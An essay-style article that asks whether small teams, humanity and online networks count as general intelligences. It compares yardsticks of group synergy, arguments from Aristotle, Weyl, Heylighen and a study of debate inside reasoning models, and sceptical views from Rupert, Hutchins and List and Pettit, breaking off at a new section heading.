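# Human groups as general intelligences: small teams, whole societies and online networks compared

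## What it means to call a group a general intelligence

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, rather than any one member, to solve problems. Psychologists look for it in small teams, biologists in schools of fish, and computer scientists in swarms of robots. Alongside this research, some people make the stronger claim that some human groups are themselves general intelligences, made of people and their tools, with abilities beyond those of any member. These groups range from teams of four to eight people, to social networks such as Twitter, to the whole of humanity. Some of the claim's proponents also take such groups as evidence of how fast a system can outpace its parts.

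*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treats institutions as historical examples of constructed intelligences that regularly outperform individuals. Elon Musk made the case for social networks famous when, soon after buying Twitter, he called it a "collective, cybernetic super-intelligence" because its users have billions of two-way interactions a day. Bak-Coleman (2022) replied in *On Elon Musk's Vision of Twitter as a Hive Mind* that the number of interactions matters far less than their structure.

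### Parts, links and memory

One way to compare such different groups is to draw each as a network. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) represent agents as nodes and the relations between them as links, and they let a node stand for a whole group when the group behaves as a unit.

In a small team, the nodes are the members and the tools they use, such as a whiteboard, a spreadsheet or a search engine. Four people form six pairs and eight people form twenty-eight, which is few enough that anyone can talk directly to anyone else. The team's memory is partly in its notes and partly in its members' heads, and much of it is knowing whom to ask. For example, an engineer who has never read the contract knows which colleague has.

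Humanity has about eight billion members, and each can talk to only a tiny fraction of the others, so most links between them run through schools, firms, states, publications and markets. A baker can learn from a rise in the price of wheat that supply is short, without ever meeting a farmer. The shared memory consists of writing, law, machines and taught habits, and it outlasts everyone who contributes to it. The result is cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone.

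The nodes of a social network are accounts, most run by people and some by organisations or programs. Follows, replies and reposts link them, but ranking software also determines which posts reach millions of readers and which reach almost none. The network's memory consists of old posts, follower lists and like counts. One company can alter all of these links in an afternoon, whereas nobody can do the same to the links across humanity as a whole.

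### General, cognitive, hybrid

General intelligence here means the ability to do well across many different kinds of cognitive task, including new ones. Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, points out that the literature treats intelligence either as a collection of skills at particular tasks or as a general ability to learn. The difference is large for groups. A hospital has a broad collection of skills, since it can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors and can widen its range further by hiring. To count as generally intelligent under this definition, it would also have to cope with new problems that it had hired nobody to handle.

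*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes collective intelligence as a group's ability across a wide variety of tasks. It treats the c factor, a single statistical factor said to predict how well a group does across many tasks, as a sign that groups have an equivalent of general intelligence.

"Cognitive system" is a weaker term. It covers anything that takes in information, stores it, transforms it and uses it to solve problems or guide action, so a payroll office is a cognitive system. The definition does not require understanding or experience, so a person can accept that a team is a cognitive system and still deny that it has a mind.

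Cui and Yasseri use "hybrid intelligence" mainly for groups that include AI systems as members. In the broader sense, the term covers any system in which people solve problems together with tools, records, software or AI models. All three cases then qualify, but they depend on their tools to different degrees. A team that loses its notes can carry on, though less well. Humanity without writing would lose most of its science, and Twitter without its software would not exist. A person with a library card already draws on the memory of the larger group, so a fair comparison between a group and "one person" has to state which tools each side may use.

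### Aristotle's feast

The idea that many ordinary minds can together form a superior one goes back at least to the fourth century BC. In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle considers who should hold supreme power in a state and finds some truth in the case for the many. He writes that ordinary people who meet together may be better than the few good, "just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner" paid for by one person. Each brings some virtue and prudence, he argues, and together they resemble a single man with "many feet, and hands, and senses". His example is the judging of music and poetry, where different people understand different parts and together they understand the whole.

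He was almost immediately unsure whether the principle applies to every democracy or to all bodies of men. He thought that "in some cases it is impossible of application", because the same reasoning would otherwise hold for animals. He also considered the objection that only a physician can properly judge a physician. He answered it only for some arts, such as building, where the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does. In the end he would let the many elect officials and call them to account, but not hold the great offices individually.

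Scholars dispute how much of the modern idea is in Aristotle's chapter. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argued in 2016 that it defends citizens' equal capacity for political judgement, not the superior accuracy of crowds. Even on the traditional reading, Aristotle's two images differ in whether they require coordination. Guests at a shared feast can cook in separate kitchens without altering each other's dishes, but the man with many hands has to coordinate them.

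### Combining judgements and working together

The wisdom of crowds is the accuracy that comes from averaging or voting over many separate judgements, without collaboration. If people err in different directions when they guess a weight, their errors partly cancel in the average. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics for votes in 1785. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three people is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8 per cent. With 101 people, it is right about 98 per cent of the time, even though the voters have learned nothing from one another. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger crowds do worse.

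In collaboration, by contrast, members change each other's thinking. One person proposes an idea, another finds the flaw, and the next proposal starts from there. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which Shaw compared individuals with groups of four on reasoning problems. On the two problems that no one solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Members can't correct each other this way when their separate answers are simply tallied.

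Talking also has a drawback, because people who hear each other's views no longer err independently. Yang and Sandberg cite experiments in which social influence improved a group's performance and others in which it did damage, and they regard the matter as unsettled. The line between combining and collaborating is also blurred. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, combines judgements through its prices, but traders can see those prices and react to them. Twitter also involves both. A like is close to a vote, a reply may change someone's mind, and the visible count of likes influences the next person to read the post.

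### Four yardsticks

A group may be "smarter than its parts" in one sense but not in another. Hill's 1982 review of experiments distinguished between comparing a group with an individual, with the most competent individual, with the pooled responses of people who had not interacted, and with mathematical models of performance.

A group has weak synergy, the lowest standard, if it outperforms its average member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) computes this by subtracting the members' mean score from the group's score. Strong synergy is a higher standard that compares the group with its best member. Meslec and colleagues require the group to exceed its best member, whereas *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study of teams of AI models, also counts a tie. The looser definition is more convenient,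 provided that writers who mean "exceeds its best member" say so.

A third comparison isolates what interaction adds by setting the group against the same members working apart, with their answers combined by some rule. *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question* (Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer, 2020) reports an experiment in which advanced medical students diagnosed simulated emergency patients. Individuals were right in 50 per cent of cases and real pairs in 67.78 per cent. The researchers also paired the solo students at random, a thousand times over, and took the more confident student's diagnosis as each artificial pair's answer. These pairs were right in 56.73 per cent of cases. By this measure, most of the real pairs' gain came from working together, though combining the answers of three students working apart would have produced better results than a real pair.

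Other experiments come out differently. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* discusses a visual task on which pairs beat individuals, but taking the more confident of two people's answers, with no conversation, produces the same gain. Without this comparison, the two results would look alike.

The most demanding standard is pass@n, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@n equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. No rule for picking among separate answers can do better, because it cannot pick an answer that nobody gave. Pappu and colleagues use a similar measure, "At Least One Correct", as the upper bound for a team that always finds and follows the member with the right answer. To exceed that bound, a group has to produce answers that none of its members would have reached alone. The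 medical pairs offer no evidence of this, because two independent attempts at 50 per cent give a pass@2 of 75 per cent, which is higher than the real pairs achieved. The true upper bound was probably lower, since both students tend to get hard cases wrong, but we cannot tell how much lower from the published percentages.

A small example illustrates all four. Four people score 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent on a test of open-ended questions. Working as a team, they score 65 per cent.

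| Yardstick | Score to beat | The team's 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 55 | 10 above |
| Best member | 70 | 5 below |
| Same members apart, by vote | about 82 | about 17 below |
| At least one member right | about 96 | about 31 below |

The team has weak synergy but not strong synergy. Pappu and colleagues would express the shortfall as a fraction of the best score, (70 − 65) / 70, or about 7 per cent. The first two rows follow from the scores alone. The other two assume that the members' errors are independent, and the vote also assumes that no two members give the same wrong answer. Under these assumptions, at least two members are right on 76.6 per cent of the questions, and their shared answer wins. Exactly one is right on 19.8 per cent, where the four answers all differ and a random choice among them is right a quarter of the time. All four are wrong on the remaining 3.6 per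 cent.

In practice, members' errors overlap, which lowers the figures in the bottom rows. If the weaker members knew nothing that the strongest did not, the chance of at least one right answer would be only 70 per cent. So a group's advantage depends on both how much its members know and how that knowledge is spread among them. It also depends on the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested individuals and groups on problems of varying complexity and found that complexity affected how the two compared. A win on one test is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, which requires a group to do well on many kinds of task.

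These measures are also harder to use on larger groups. No experimenter can rerun history with eight billion people who never meet, and pass@n is almost uninformative at that scale. If every living person had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding the answer to a problem, about eight thousand people would find it. The difficult part is recognising those eight thousand among the rest, which is a job for institutions.

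### One thinker, a large lead, a growing lead

People who compare groups with minds tend to treat three questions as one: whether the group is a single thinker, how much more capable it is than its members, and how fast that advantage grows.

Whether a group is a single thinker is a question about what kind of thing it is. Casadei notes that it may be useful to take a "collective stance" and view the human species as a single organism, and adds that philosophers dispute whether a group can have intentions. Test scores can't be used to answer this question, because the team in the example scores 65 whether or not it has a mind of its own.

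A group's lead over a single member can be measured, but its size depends on what one counts. AI Impacts gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, though the therapy each patient gets may be no better. Nick Bostrom similarly separates more thinking from better thinking when he divides superintelligence into speed, collective and quality kinds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has proposed a far stricter standard called instrumental efficiency. An agent meets it if no observer can foreseeably improve on its choices, given its goal. A group could beat all its members on every test and still fail this standard by making mistakes that an outsider can foresee.

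A group's lead over its best member can grow more slowly than its score, because members improve too. Suppose a team's score rises from 65 to 75 over a year while its best member's rises from 70 to 78. The team has gained ten points, but only two relative to that member, and it is still behind. A lead that grows by the same amount every year also falls short of an intelligence explosion, in which gains in intelligence speed up further gains. Showing that kind of growth would require repeated measurements of the group and its members on the same tasks.

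## The view that human groups are already general intelligences beyond any person

On the most ambitious view of human groups, some of them have been general intelligences for thousands of years, and their members are parts of something cleverer than any of them. The view has supporters in several fields. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue for it from the history of institutions and from experiments on AI models. The economist Glen Weyl points to markets, corporations and democracies, and the systems theorist Francis Heylighen to the World Wide Web. Their claims combine into a single argument:

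1. Whether a system is intelligent depends on what it can do, and not on what it consists of or whether it has a single point of view.
2. Human groups, with their tools and records, take in information, store it and use it to solve problems.
3. Some groups achieve things in this way that no member could achieve, or even fully understand, alone.
4. These groups do well across many kinds of cognitive task, including new ones.
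5. Any system that does so is a general intelligence.

Conclusion: some human groups are general intelligences beyond any of their members.

Few people deny that groups process information. The view that they are already general intelligences is a claim about performance, so anyone who thinks intelligence requires a conscious subject will reject it. Most of its supporters' evidence is about groups achieving what no member could alone. To support their conclusion, they must also show that the same groups do well at new kinds of task, which is much harder.

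### Earlier intelligence explosions

Evans and colleagues argue that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". A mathematician, for example, could do very little mathematics without the numerals, algebra and methods of proof that other people invented, and she usually works on a problem that other people posed. Evans and colleagues therefore doubt that "human scale" is a clear standard for judging a future AI. They also reject the common picture of such an AI as one giant mind that keeps improving itself.

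They borrow from biology the idea of a major evolutionary transition, in which separate units, such as single cells, combine into a larger one, such as an animal. They think each earlier "intelligence explosion" similarly came from a new social unit of thought rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with group size. Language made cumulative culture possible. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved social knowledge into institutions, which can coordinate people over longer periods than any of their members could.

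The primate example fits this pattern badly. If animals in larger groups evolved greater intelligence, the individual animals became cleverer, perhaps because they had more companions to keep track of. Social life would then explain why each brain is so capable, but would not show that the group thinks. Writing is a better example, since a child born today has much the same brain as a Sumerian child had but can learn a great deal that no Sumerian knew. Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" loosely, to mean the arrival of a new kind of group, whether or not progress then accelerates.

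### The scribe and the grain

Their most vivid example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system. They write that he did not understand its macroeconomic function and that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They don't describe how it worked, but in a simple version, one scribe might record the barley that arrives from the fields, another might record the rations that labourers receive, and each storehouse might adjust its rations according to the tablets it gets. The city could then survive a bad harvest even if nobody had worked out how much grain it needed in total.

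This is a good example of a group achieving what no member understood, but not of a group with more general intelligence than its members. The accounting system could only keep track of grain, while the scribe could also settle a quarrel, nurse a sick goat or learn to fish. A miller may not understand why the gearing of his waterwheel works, yet he is still more intelligent than the mill, so the scribe's failure to understand the system proves little by itself.

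A supporter could reply that the accounting system is too small a unit, and that we should consider Sumerian society as a whole. People in Mesopotamia first used writing mainly to keep accounts, and their descendants used it for laws, letters and poetry. A tool made for one problem came to serve many others, which is much closer to general ability. But as a group grows, its members can solve more kinds of problem between them, and it becomes harder to say that a single system solved them.

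### Markets, democracies and common knowledge

Weyl, who works at Microsoft Research, made a similar case in November 2025 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said superintelligence is already all around us because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese manufacturing approach that began after the Second World War. Factory workers received selected information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. Weyl pointed out that nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so someone has to bet on which information matters most.

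He also theorises that common knowledge holds such systems together. Common knowledge is information that everyone has, that everyone knows everyone has, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't realise that the others see it too until a child laughs. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It’s Social* (2025) gives his political version of the point, which is that people who privately agree may still be unable to act together if they misjudge what the others believe.

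One of the best points in favour of the view is that a group's ability is more than the sum of what its members know about the world. Two societies whose members knew the same facts about the world could differ greatly in what they were able to do if people in only one of them also knew what their neighbours knew. A group can therefore lose much of its ability while its members remain as well informed as ever. Weyl thinks this is happening through censorship in China and polarising social media in the West. He favours tools such as Polis, used in Taiwan, which shows people where opposing camps agree.

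Weyl's standard for intelligence differs from the one in the argument above. In the discussion after his talk, he said that whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic matters more than whether it completes a task as a human would. A company that audits its accounts and adjusts its prices meets this standard, but so does a modern autopilot. An aircraft manufacturer can build aircraft that none of its engineers could build alone. It might still be hopeless at running a school, but that would not count against its intelligence by Weyl's standard.

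The Berkman Klein Center's abstract of the talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, also makes a more cautious claim about humanity as a whole. It lists religions, corporations, markets and democracies as existing superintelligences, but describes a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence" as something that people, their environment and their machines could become.

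### The global brain

Supporters of the global-brain hypothesis think that this planetary system is already forming. H. G. Wells described an early version of the idea in 1938, a "World Brain" that would store human knowledge, be constantly updated and be open to everyone. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) goes further and treats global society as a living system, with the market as one of its means of control. Prices regulate supply somewhat as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, by responding to the gap between the current level and a target, although nobody sets the target or monitors the whole economy.

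In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen defines distributed intelligence as a problem-solving ability that emerges from coordinated interactions among many people and their technology, rather than belonging to any single person or computer. He considers the web a nearly ideal medium for it. Musk's claim about Twitter belongs to the same tradition.

The philosopher Susan Schneider gives a more careful version of the hypothesis, centred on AI. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) argues that AI systems will become "hyperintelligent" and that at least one will become an adaptive system with global reach, closely tied to leading apps and search engines. She expects people to be nodes that exchange information with this system, and compares our position to that of an ant, which has no conception of how its colony works, although both are intelligent in their own right. She thinks people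 who scroll through social media are already nodes of this kind, because the software learns from them and changes what they see.

Schneider offers less support for the view than the phrase "global brain" suggests. She thinks hyperintelligent AI already exists and people already act as nodes, but she can't tell whether the integrated global system exists yet. In January 2025 she expected it within five to ten years if it didn't already exist. She does not claim that the whole internet will be hyperintelligent or that a global brain would be conscious. Her global brain is an AI system with people in it, whereas the scribe belonged to a group of people with tools. If the AI did most of the problem-solving in such a system, its success would not show that groups of people are general intelligences.

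### Debate inside one AI model

The main experimental evidence that Evans and colleagues cite comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Kim and colleagues collected the working of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. They compared it with the output of ordinary models without the same training.

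Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was used to check each text for signs of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, clashes between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them. After controlling for text length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and about 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. Both reasoning models also seemed to use a wider range of personalities and expertise.

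The researchers checked the method by giving the judge transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. The judge matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. Those debates had real speakers, but nobody has a verified count of the "voices" in a model's working to check the judge against.

Kim and colleagues also intervened in smaller models, because counting these patterns can't establish that they cause better answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" When they strengthened this feature while the model worked, accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1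 to 54.8 per cent. Pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

The researchers also trained a small model on Countdown puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. Self-questioning and clashes of perspective still became more common, but attempts to reconcile perspectives hardly increased. In another test, some models studied written dialogues before this training and others studied monologues that reached the same answers. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue group solved about 38 per cent of puzzles and the monologue group 28 per cent. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. In the first comparison, a model that had studied neither eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so the dialogues mainly made learning faster in that case.

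Conversation may explain only a small part of the doubling in accuracy. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a randomly chosen non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results much more often, which could improve accuracy without anything like a debate. Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of large reasoning models, but for those models Kim and colleagues have only a statistical analysis of patterns in the working. They ran their interventions on much smaller models, mostly with one arithmetic puzzle.

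Even if debate does cause the better answers, it all takes place in one model. The voices share the same training and parameters, so none can bring in a fact that the model as a whole lacks, whereas a member of a human team may know something the others don't. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. If it is one mind, the result is mostly good news for individuals, who may be able to get some of the benefits of a discussion by imagining one. And if a person who argues with herself counts as a society, then all careful reasoning is collective by definition, and the claim no longer distinguishes a team from a person.

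Debates among separate models are closer to the human case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Du and colleagues in which several instances of a model criticised each other's answers over several rounds and reached a more accurate consensus. It also describes ReConcile, which arranges a round-table discussion among models. ReConcile's developers found that using different underlying models was critical, which fits the idea that groups gain from members who differ. This evidence is about AI models on particular tests, not about markets or states.

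### Mixed societies of people and AI agents

Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people interacting with a far larger number of AI agents, programs that pursue tasks with some independence. They compare its growth to that of a city. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, divide the work among the copies and merge the results.

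They think such a society would need institutions more than it would need well-behaved individuals. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, no matter who fills them, and they want similar roles for AI agents. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might examine a risk assessment made by the government's AI.

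This forecast assumes that the historical pattern will continue. The pattern consists of a handful of cases, and in those since the invention of language every member had a human brain, so it provides little evidence about a society in which one member is vastly more capable than the rest. The self-copying agent also fits poorly with the view that good reasoning comes from diverse perspectives, because its copies start out with identical knowledge. An engineer could just as well call them one program running many processes.

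### From remarkable results to general ability

A system that produces something none of its members understands may be unable to produce anything else. A wheat market, for example, can't diagnose an illness. A society with a thousand such systems might still be unable to solve a new kind of problem, just as a hospital with many specialists might be.

Shour (2009), in *A theory of intelligence*, tried to bridge this gap by proposing that a society has one general problem-solving capacity, which it uses for language, science, business and music alike. He reasoned that its stocks of solved problems of different kinds should therefore grow at the same rate. For a stock that grows from N₁ to N₂ over t decades, the rate is r = ln(N₂/N₁)/t. A vocabulary that doubled in a century would have grown at about 6.9 per cent per decade, and on his hypothesis other kinds of collective problem-solving should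 have advanced at the same rate. Shour compared the growth of the English vocabulary with improvements in average IQ and in the efficiency of lighting.

Shour's proposal has the merit of being falsifiable, but matching rates would be poor evidence for it, because they could have a common cause, such as a growing population with more people working on everything. It is also unclear why a new word and a brighter lamp should count as comparable amounts of progress. Shour argues that what holds for individuals must hold even more strongly for societies, because differences between people average out in a large population. But an average describes a typical person and doesn't show what typical people can do together.

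The case for groups as general intelligences would be more convincing if they could handle problems they had not prepared for. Players of Foldit, an online game that presents protein folding as a puzzle, solved problems that specialists had been unable to solve for years. These problems were new, but they were all of one kind, and the game's designers had already turned them into puzzles that amateurs could attempt.

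Heylighen's theory of *Challenge Propagation* suggests how a group might handle less familiar problems. A challenge is anything that prompts someone to act, and it passes from one agent to another much as activation spreads through a neural network. Suppose a village nurse sees a fever she doesn't recognise and sends a sample to a laboratory, which then alerts virologists abroad. If one of them already knows the answer, the group has only found the right member. To exceed pass@n, its members would have to build the answer together. The theory models how problems could travel, so it doesn't show how often groups build answers this way.

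Humanity as a whole is the strongest candidate for a group with general intelligence. Some people who work on AI safety call it the most general intelligence in existence and compare it to a single organism in which individuals sometimes act as brain cells. They are obviously right in one sense, because whatever any person can do, some part of humanity can do. But the same would be true of eight billion people who had never spoken to each other. The claim is interesting only if humanity can bring the right people to a problem and then act on what they find.

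No individual comes close to humanity's breadth of knowledge or its ability to design a machine as complicated as a rocket. Yet humanity is arguably worse than an average person at keeping to a long-term plan, deciding which of its goals matter most and reaching the truth on emotionally charged questions. This profile is similar to that of today's language models, which Schneider calls "savants" because they combine extraordinary skills with failings that normal adults don't have. For example, humanity may pursue two conflicting goals for decades, even when most of its members can see the conflict, whereas a person who notices such a conflict in her own goals can choose between them in an afternoon.

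## The view that only the members think

A sceptic would say that humanity fails to choose between its goals because humanity does not think and has no goals. Individual people have goals, which they pursue by talking, trading, voting and writing things down. On this view, the members of a group do all of its thinking, and a phrase such as "the company believes" is shorthand for what some of them think and do. This was the usual view among philosophers and cognitive scientists when Huebner (2008) set out to refute it in *Distributing cognition*. Sceptics can admit that an aircraft manufacturer builds things that none of its engineers could build alone, and deny only that explaining the aircraft requires a further mind besides those of the engineers.

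### Who hired Sally?

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert asks whether groups have cognitive states, which are roughly the states that produce intelligent behaviour, such as beliefs and intentions. He leaves out consciousness because groups so clearly seem to lack it that arguing against it would be too easy.

People often say things like "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". Suppose Microsoft then hires someone called Sally, who receives a letter of offer, an office key and a salary. The members of a hiring committee voted for her, the human resources staff talked to one another, and somebody sent the letter. These people's thoughts and messages already explain everything that happened, so an extra intention belonging to Microsoft itself would have nothing left to explain. Rupert's argument is:

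1. If nobody can show that group cognitive states do explanatory work of their own, and we have no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.
2. Nobody has shown this, and we have no independent reason to believe in them.

Conclusion: we should tentatively conclude that groups have no cognitive states.

The claim about Microsoft can still be true. According to the 2000 census, the average American family had 3.14 members, though no actual family did. Facts about actual families make the census claim true, and facts about employees could likewise make the claim about Microsoft true.

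Rupert treats animal groups in the same way. If 80 per cent of the food in an area is at one site and 20 per cent at another, roughly 80 per cent of the animals will often go to the first site. The group need not have worked out this efficient split, because a single great tit already divides its own visits in about the same proportion, and the visits of a hundred such birds add up to the same pattern.

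### Sally's neurons

One objection is that this argument would also rule out Sally's mind. Her neurons presumably explain her behaviour completely, which would leave nothing for her beliefs to explain.

Rupert has two answers. The first is that each of us has independent evidence of having thoughts, even if we are often wrong about which thoughts caused our actions. Nobody has this kind of evidence about Microsoft. The second is that beliefs and neurons belong to different sciences. Psychology describes patterns that neuroscience can't describe neatly, because many different brain states could amount to the same belief. But a company's intentions would be the same kind of thing as its employees' intentions. Once the employees' intentions explain the hiring, adding an intention of the company's is redundant.

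The second answer works only if groups have no patterns that are awkward to describe one person at a time, and some groups do seem to have them. A shop might refuse to negotiate on price for fifty years while its entire staff changes several times. A history of who believed what would differ from decade to decade, even though the policy stayed the same. Rupert would reply that each new employee learned the policy and decided to follow it, so the pattern only combines familiar individual ones. That seems right about the shop, but it is harder to tell in advance whether the reply will hold for every group. Rupert agrees that the question is empirical and that future evidence could favour group cognitive states.

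### Which explanation is simpler?

In *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, Sprevak and Statham (2015) dispute the assumption that leaving out the group mind makes an explanation simpler. They suppose for the sake of argument that we could explain Microsoft's behaviour with or without a group mind, and compare the two explanations on three measures.

The first measure is the number of kinds of thing that each explanation requires. The individual explanation already includes beliefs and intentions, so attributing some to Microsoft adds no new kind. The second is the number of things of each kind. Microsoft's "cognitive architecture" is just its organisational structure, which the individual explanation has to describe anyway. A chief executive who intends to develop one new operating system also intends to develop fewer than two, fewer than three, and so on. If the individual explanation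 already involves an unlimited number of intentions, adding Microsoft's few beliefs and intentions does not increase the total. The third measure is length. We can say that the company retrieved something from its long-term memory instead of describing how an employee found a file, understood it and told her colleagues.

The point about unlimited intentions proves too much, because it would equally let us attribute intentions to a toaster without making our theory any less simple. The point about length is better, although a short description can be useful without being literally true, as when a chess player says that a simple program "wants" to castle. Sprevak and Statham claim only that we can't use simplicity to decide whether groups think. To show that they do, someone would need to find thinking that the individual explanation leaves out.

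### Navigation by committee

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins looked for it on the bridges of US Navy ships. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats a ship's navigation team, with its instruments and charts, as a single computational system. At sea, one person can usually do the navigation. Near a harbour, the ship needs a new position every few minutes, and the work may be too much for any individual, so a team does it together:

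1. Observers on each side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off their bearings as three-digit numbers.
2. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross.

The information starts as an angle between the ship and a lighthouse, then becomes a number, a spoken report, an entry in the log and a pencil line. Hutchins describes this movement from one medium to another as the computation itself. Much of it happens outside anyone's head, and an observer can do his part without thinking of the number as a direction.

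The system also catches its own mistakes. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always draws three, which normally form a small triangle. An error in one bearing makes the triangle larger. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report surprisingly high error rates on the ships they observed, but the teams caught virtually all the errors themselves. One reason is that sailors begin with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and later move on to plotting, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Some ships also have an evaluator, who checks the work without doing any of the calculations.

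*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a large ship entering a harbour when a breakdown disabled an important piece of navigational equipment. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new way of dividing the work. It looked like the plan of a good designer, but parts of it arose without anyone reflecting on them, as each person adapted to his own task. Hutchins concludes that the solution was "clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it.

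A sceptic can accept everything in this story except the conclusion. Each sailor noticed something, thought about it and changed what he did, and the new arrangement was the result. The ship does differ from the great tits, because each bird behaves like a small version of the flock, while no sailor's behaviour resembles the whole computation. The team's abilities depend on who passes what to whom, not just on how much they talk. When Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks, he found that more communication was not always better. But the sceptic always meant to include the members' messages and tools in the explanation.

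The navigation team is a cognitive system, as defined earlier, but that doesn't mean the team itself thinks in addition to the sailors. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig separates the two ideas in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*. Group-level cognition would require mental states that belong to the group itself and whose meaning doesn't come from anyone else. The pencil lines on the chart don't seem to meet this requirement, because they mean something only to people who can read them.

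### Three judges and a contract

A stronger argument for group minds starts from cases in which the group holds a view that its members reject. Hutchins's sailors are not such a case, because they never disagree with their team about where the ship is.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour would have breached a contract of that kind. The judges think as follows:

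| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other, a result known as the discursive dilemma. If each judge decided each of the first two questions by tossing a coin, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 per cent of the time.

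The court could vote on the two premises and accept what follows from them. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or it could vote directly on liability and find him not liable. To be consistent, it would then have to deny that there was a valid contract or that there was a breach, although a majority accepts each of these. If the court gives consistent answers to all three questions, most of its judges will reject at least one of them.

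A group can even decide to do something that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different claim, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each claim still has the support of two workers. If they vote on each claim separately, the group will approve the sacrifice.

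A better voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can always produce complete and consistent judgements, including everything that follows from them, if it accepts any combination of rational individual views and treats all members and all questions alike. The case of the three judges shows why. Two of them accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there were not both. A rule that treats judges and questions alike must accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, it must accept that there were both a contract and a breach, because its judgements have to be complete. But it must then accept that there was a contract, which contradicts its rejection of that claim.

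Groups can avoid contradicting themselves in several ways, but most have drawbacks. They can give one person the final say, or give the premises priority, but either method will sometimes override a majority. They can also require a very large majority. With three questions, the threshold that guarantees consistency is more than two-thirds. For three judges that means unanimity, and this court would then have no opinion on anything. Some groups need none of these methods because their members can be lined up from left to right so that the supporters of each claim are all on one side of its opponents. If such a group has an odd number of members, it can vote on every question without contradicting itself, because the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. So a group may have to overrule most of its members to stay consistent only if their views don't line up this way and it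 must answer every question.

### From a view of its own to a mind of its own

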